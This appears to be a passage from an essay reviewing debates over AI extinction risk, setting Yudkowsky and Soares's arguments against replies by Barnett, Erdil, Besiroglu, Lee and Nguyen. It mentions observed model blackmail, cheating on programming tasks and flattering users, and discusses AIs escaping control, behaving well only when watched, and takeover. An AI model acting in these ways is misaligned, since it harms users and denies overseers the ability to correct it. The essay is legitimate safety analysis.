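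This shows that having several plans is not enough, but the example also assumes much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to prove. People in 1100 could make glass, though they knew no more chemistry than those trying to make gold, so the example fits AI only if alignment resembles making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention rabies, which doctors who believed in the four humours could not have cured. But Louis Pasteur used a rabies vaccine successfully in 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was. He had a partial theory, that microbes cause disease, and years of experiments on animals. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably answer that Pasteur's failures killed rabbits and dogs, and that he could try again.

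*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* also denies that the argument is a demand for certainty. It says that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof depends on assumptions about the physical world. Its example is a computer attack called Rowhammer, in which a program with no way to write to a particular memory cell disturbs it electrically by rapidly changing the cells on either side. A proof that assumed ideal transistors would have wrongly ruled this out.

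They think superintelligence built with present knowledge would predictably kill everyone. That is a much stronger claim than saying nobody knows what would happen, and ignorance alone can't support it. They also claim that training produces goals only loosely related to the ones developers intend. Someone who can't predict the winning number in a lottery can still be nearly sure that a particular ticket will lose. The same reasoning applies to an AI if its possible goals are as varied as lottery numbers and only a few of them would let people survive, but not if training narrows those goals to something close to what developers want.

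The comparison with alchemy is therefore less central to the book than the chapter title suggests. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* on whether intelligence is understandable says that a superhuman AI could kill people even if nobody could ever understand it. The authors think the possibility of a mature science matters mainly for what humanity should do after it has stopped building such systems.

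### Objections from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published their reply on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded, so they have an interest in the outcome. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about future superintelligence but no clear, checkable predictions about earlier systems. When chatbots turned out to be mostly friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answered that this was weak evidence of the chatbots' goals, because developers had trained them to sound friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

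The comparison is fair up to a point, but people trust the colleague partly because they have long experience with other people. People have only a few years' experience with chatbots and none with superintelligence. One commenter on the essay objected that a logical argument can count as evidence even when nobody can yet observe the danger. Still, if no observation of today's models could count against a theory, such observations can't give anyone much reason to be confident in it.

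Yudkowsky and Soares do cite observations, such as a model attempting blackmail, another cheating on programming tasks, and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", which they take as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human. Their reply weakens the claim that the drives are alien but is less reassuring about the danger, since a superhuman blackmailer with human motives would also be dangerous.

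Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to the idea that training produces unpredictable goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected for having offspring but produced people who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They therefore think training is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

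This is a reason to expect a closer match between training and behaviour than evolution produced, but it doesn't show how close the match will be. Narrow training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile in conversations unrelated to code.

### How many chances will developers get?

Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp division between before and after. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer over many versions, and OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them. They expect a long intermediate period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Similarly, nobody could easily shut down Microsoft today, but it could not wipe out humanity. Other critics also question this division. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* identifies a sharp threshold as an unstated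 assumption of the book. In a review that *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes, Clara Collier argues that even fairly fast progress would leave "more than one shot at the goal" if it were continuous.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments that gradual AI progress might not make us safer. The first compares developing AI to enslaving young dragons. Whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly, once they are adults they will act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would help with dragons, because dragons don't exist. The second argument, from *Will there be warning shots?*, is more useful. It says that gradual change can make people ignore warnings. If an AI tries a little harder to escape each time, each attempt seems familiar. There may also be no unmistakable warning while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous.

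The answer depends partly on how long the intermediate period lasts, which nobody knows. Suppose an AI's time horizon has to grow tenfold between the first failures that people notice and the first that they could not survive. At the latest rate that METR has measured, that would take about a year. A company might release several models in that time, which would give it more than one chance, but not many. The change may also not be gradual. On the British test network Zero Energy, one OpenAI model failed every attempt to break in, and its successor succeeded on every completed run. Even gradual progress helps only if the failures of weaker models resemble those of stronger ones. A fix that stops today's chatbots from flattering users may do nothing about a future system that behaves well only when it expects people to check.

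### Would an unpredictable AI win?

Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people can't reliably predict what training will produce. But in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that this point counts against the rest of their story. They guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life from DNA. Lee replies that living things, like trained AI systems, are the product of a long and messy process. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, he writes, a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments on them just as people do. He thinks the same applies to wars and elections.

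Lee also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because they controlled the resources. Lee expects rival companies to build AIs of similar ability within months of each other, so people should be able to ask one AI for help against a hostile one. Similarly, someone playing chess against a computer can run another copy of the same program and follow its advice, with about an even chance of winning.

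His first point is a good one, because the lack of a theory would limit AIs as well as people. But it would limit what an AI could do quickly more than what it could do eventually, and an attacker doesn't need to predict everything to do great damage. His last point depends on whether people can trust the second AI. If its developers trained it in much the same way as the first and can't tell what its goals are either, its advice may be no safer. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about asking AI to solve alignment. Developers could keep asking for new proposals until one was so complicated that they could find no flaw in it, even though it might still have one.

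### Does reliable behaviour require a full theory?

Some commenters on Soares's 2023 post thought he was asking for too much understanding. One argued that rewriting a network as an efficient machine would require detailed knowledge of its inner workings, while building a network that behaves well might only require a design and a training method that reliably produce certain broad properties. Another pointed out that KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than most people, doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, so great skill at a task does not by itself make a system resist control.

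Boyle's gas law and Mendeleev's periodic table are good precedents for the first commenter's idea, because both worked before anyone could explain them. KataGo is a weaker precedent for the systems Soares is worried about. It only chooses moves in a game, while Soares expects developers to build AIs that pursue results in the world over long periods, because such AIs would be useful.

Without a theory, it is also hard to know where a rule stops applying. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the example of a car's differential, the gears that let the wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic's model predicts exactly how the gears turn while their teeth interlock, and it clearly does not cover teeth that have worn away. Mendeleev had no such indication that his periodic table would fail near the lanthanides. A broad rule about AI behavior could likewise be right for every system tested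 so far and wrong for the first one powerful enough to matter.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog takes a position between the two sides. Its author thinks researchers are unlikely to understand AI well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they do, but expects people to "muddle through" without that understanding.

Soares argues that even if the lack of a theory is dangerous, researchers should not hurry to develop one. He expects a science of AI to make systems more powerful before it makes them easier to direct, because someone who understands why a network works badly can use that knowledge to improve it. He also doubts that regulators could judge competing safety plans while the science is immature. One company might report that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its model has failed a test of deception, and officials would have no accepted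 theory for deciding whether either result matters. He recommends stopping development altogether rather than pausing it to give alignment researchers more time. His prediction that more powerful systems will come first could be wrong. The width rule that lets engineers choose settings for large networks by testing small ones supports it, because the rule mainly makes training cheaper, but a reliable way to read a model's goals might help safety first.

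### What testing can replace

Nguyen explains more generally when people can manage without a theory. Aircraft engineers test their designs, but they already have a theory that limits how an aircraft can behave. In AI, he argues, testing takes the place of theory. This works well when people can measure success. A team that wants a model to solve more equations can count the solved ones, keep whatever raises the count, and tolerate the occasional failure.

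He thinks the situation is reversed for alignment, which also concerns what a system must not do, such as help someone design a biological weapon. One example is enough to show that a model can do something, but no set of examples can show that it never will. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, so developers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

Statistics gives a limited guarantee. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that

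failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. With a million uses a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. That rate would be excellent for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but far too high for a system that might help to cause a pandemic.

The guarantee also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for prompts that nobody tested. Nguyen mentions several other ways a tested model can go wrong. Someone can plant harmful examples in its training data, or remove the safeguards from a model that is free to download. Improving a score can also cause problems, since chatbots trained to please users may learn to agree with users who are wrong.

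Mathematical proof can establish that something will never happen under stated assumptions. Nguyen cites proofs that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer, and others about machines that a network controls. But these methods are hard to apply to large models, and they work only when someone can define the forbidden behaviour exactly. An engineer can define a forbidden memory address, but nobody has an exact definition of manipulating a user. Nguyen concludes that developers will have to find out whether a system keeps its intended goals in conditions it wasn't trained on.

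How easily people can score a task doesn't determine how much harm a failure would do. An AI that organises a wedding badly does limited harm, even though the result is hard to score. Programs are easy to test, but a model that writes excellent ones might still insert a security flaw in rare circumstances. An AI could therefore improve quickly on checkable work while people learned little about what it would never do.

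When testing can't rule out a failure, people can still prepare for one. A hospital with paper records can keep working after an attack on its computers, whatever caused the attack. Such preparation wouldn't help against the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because that failure would kill everyone.
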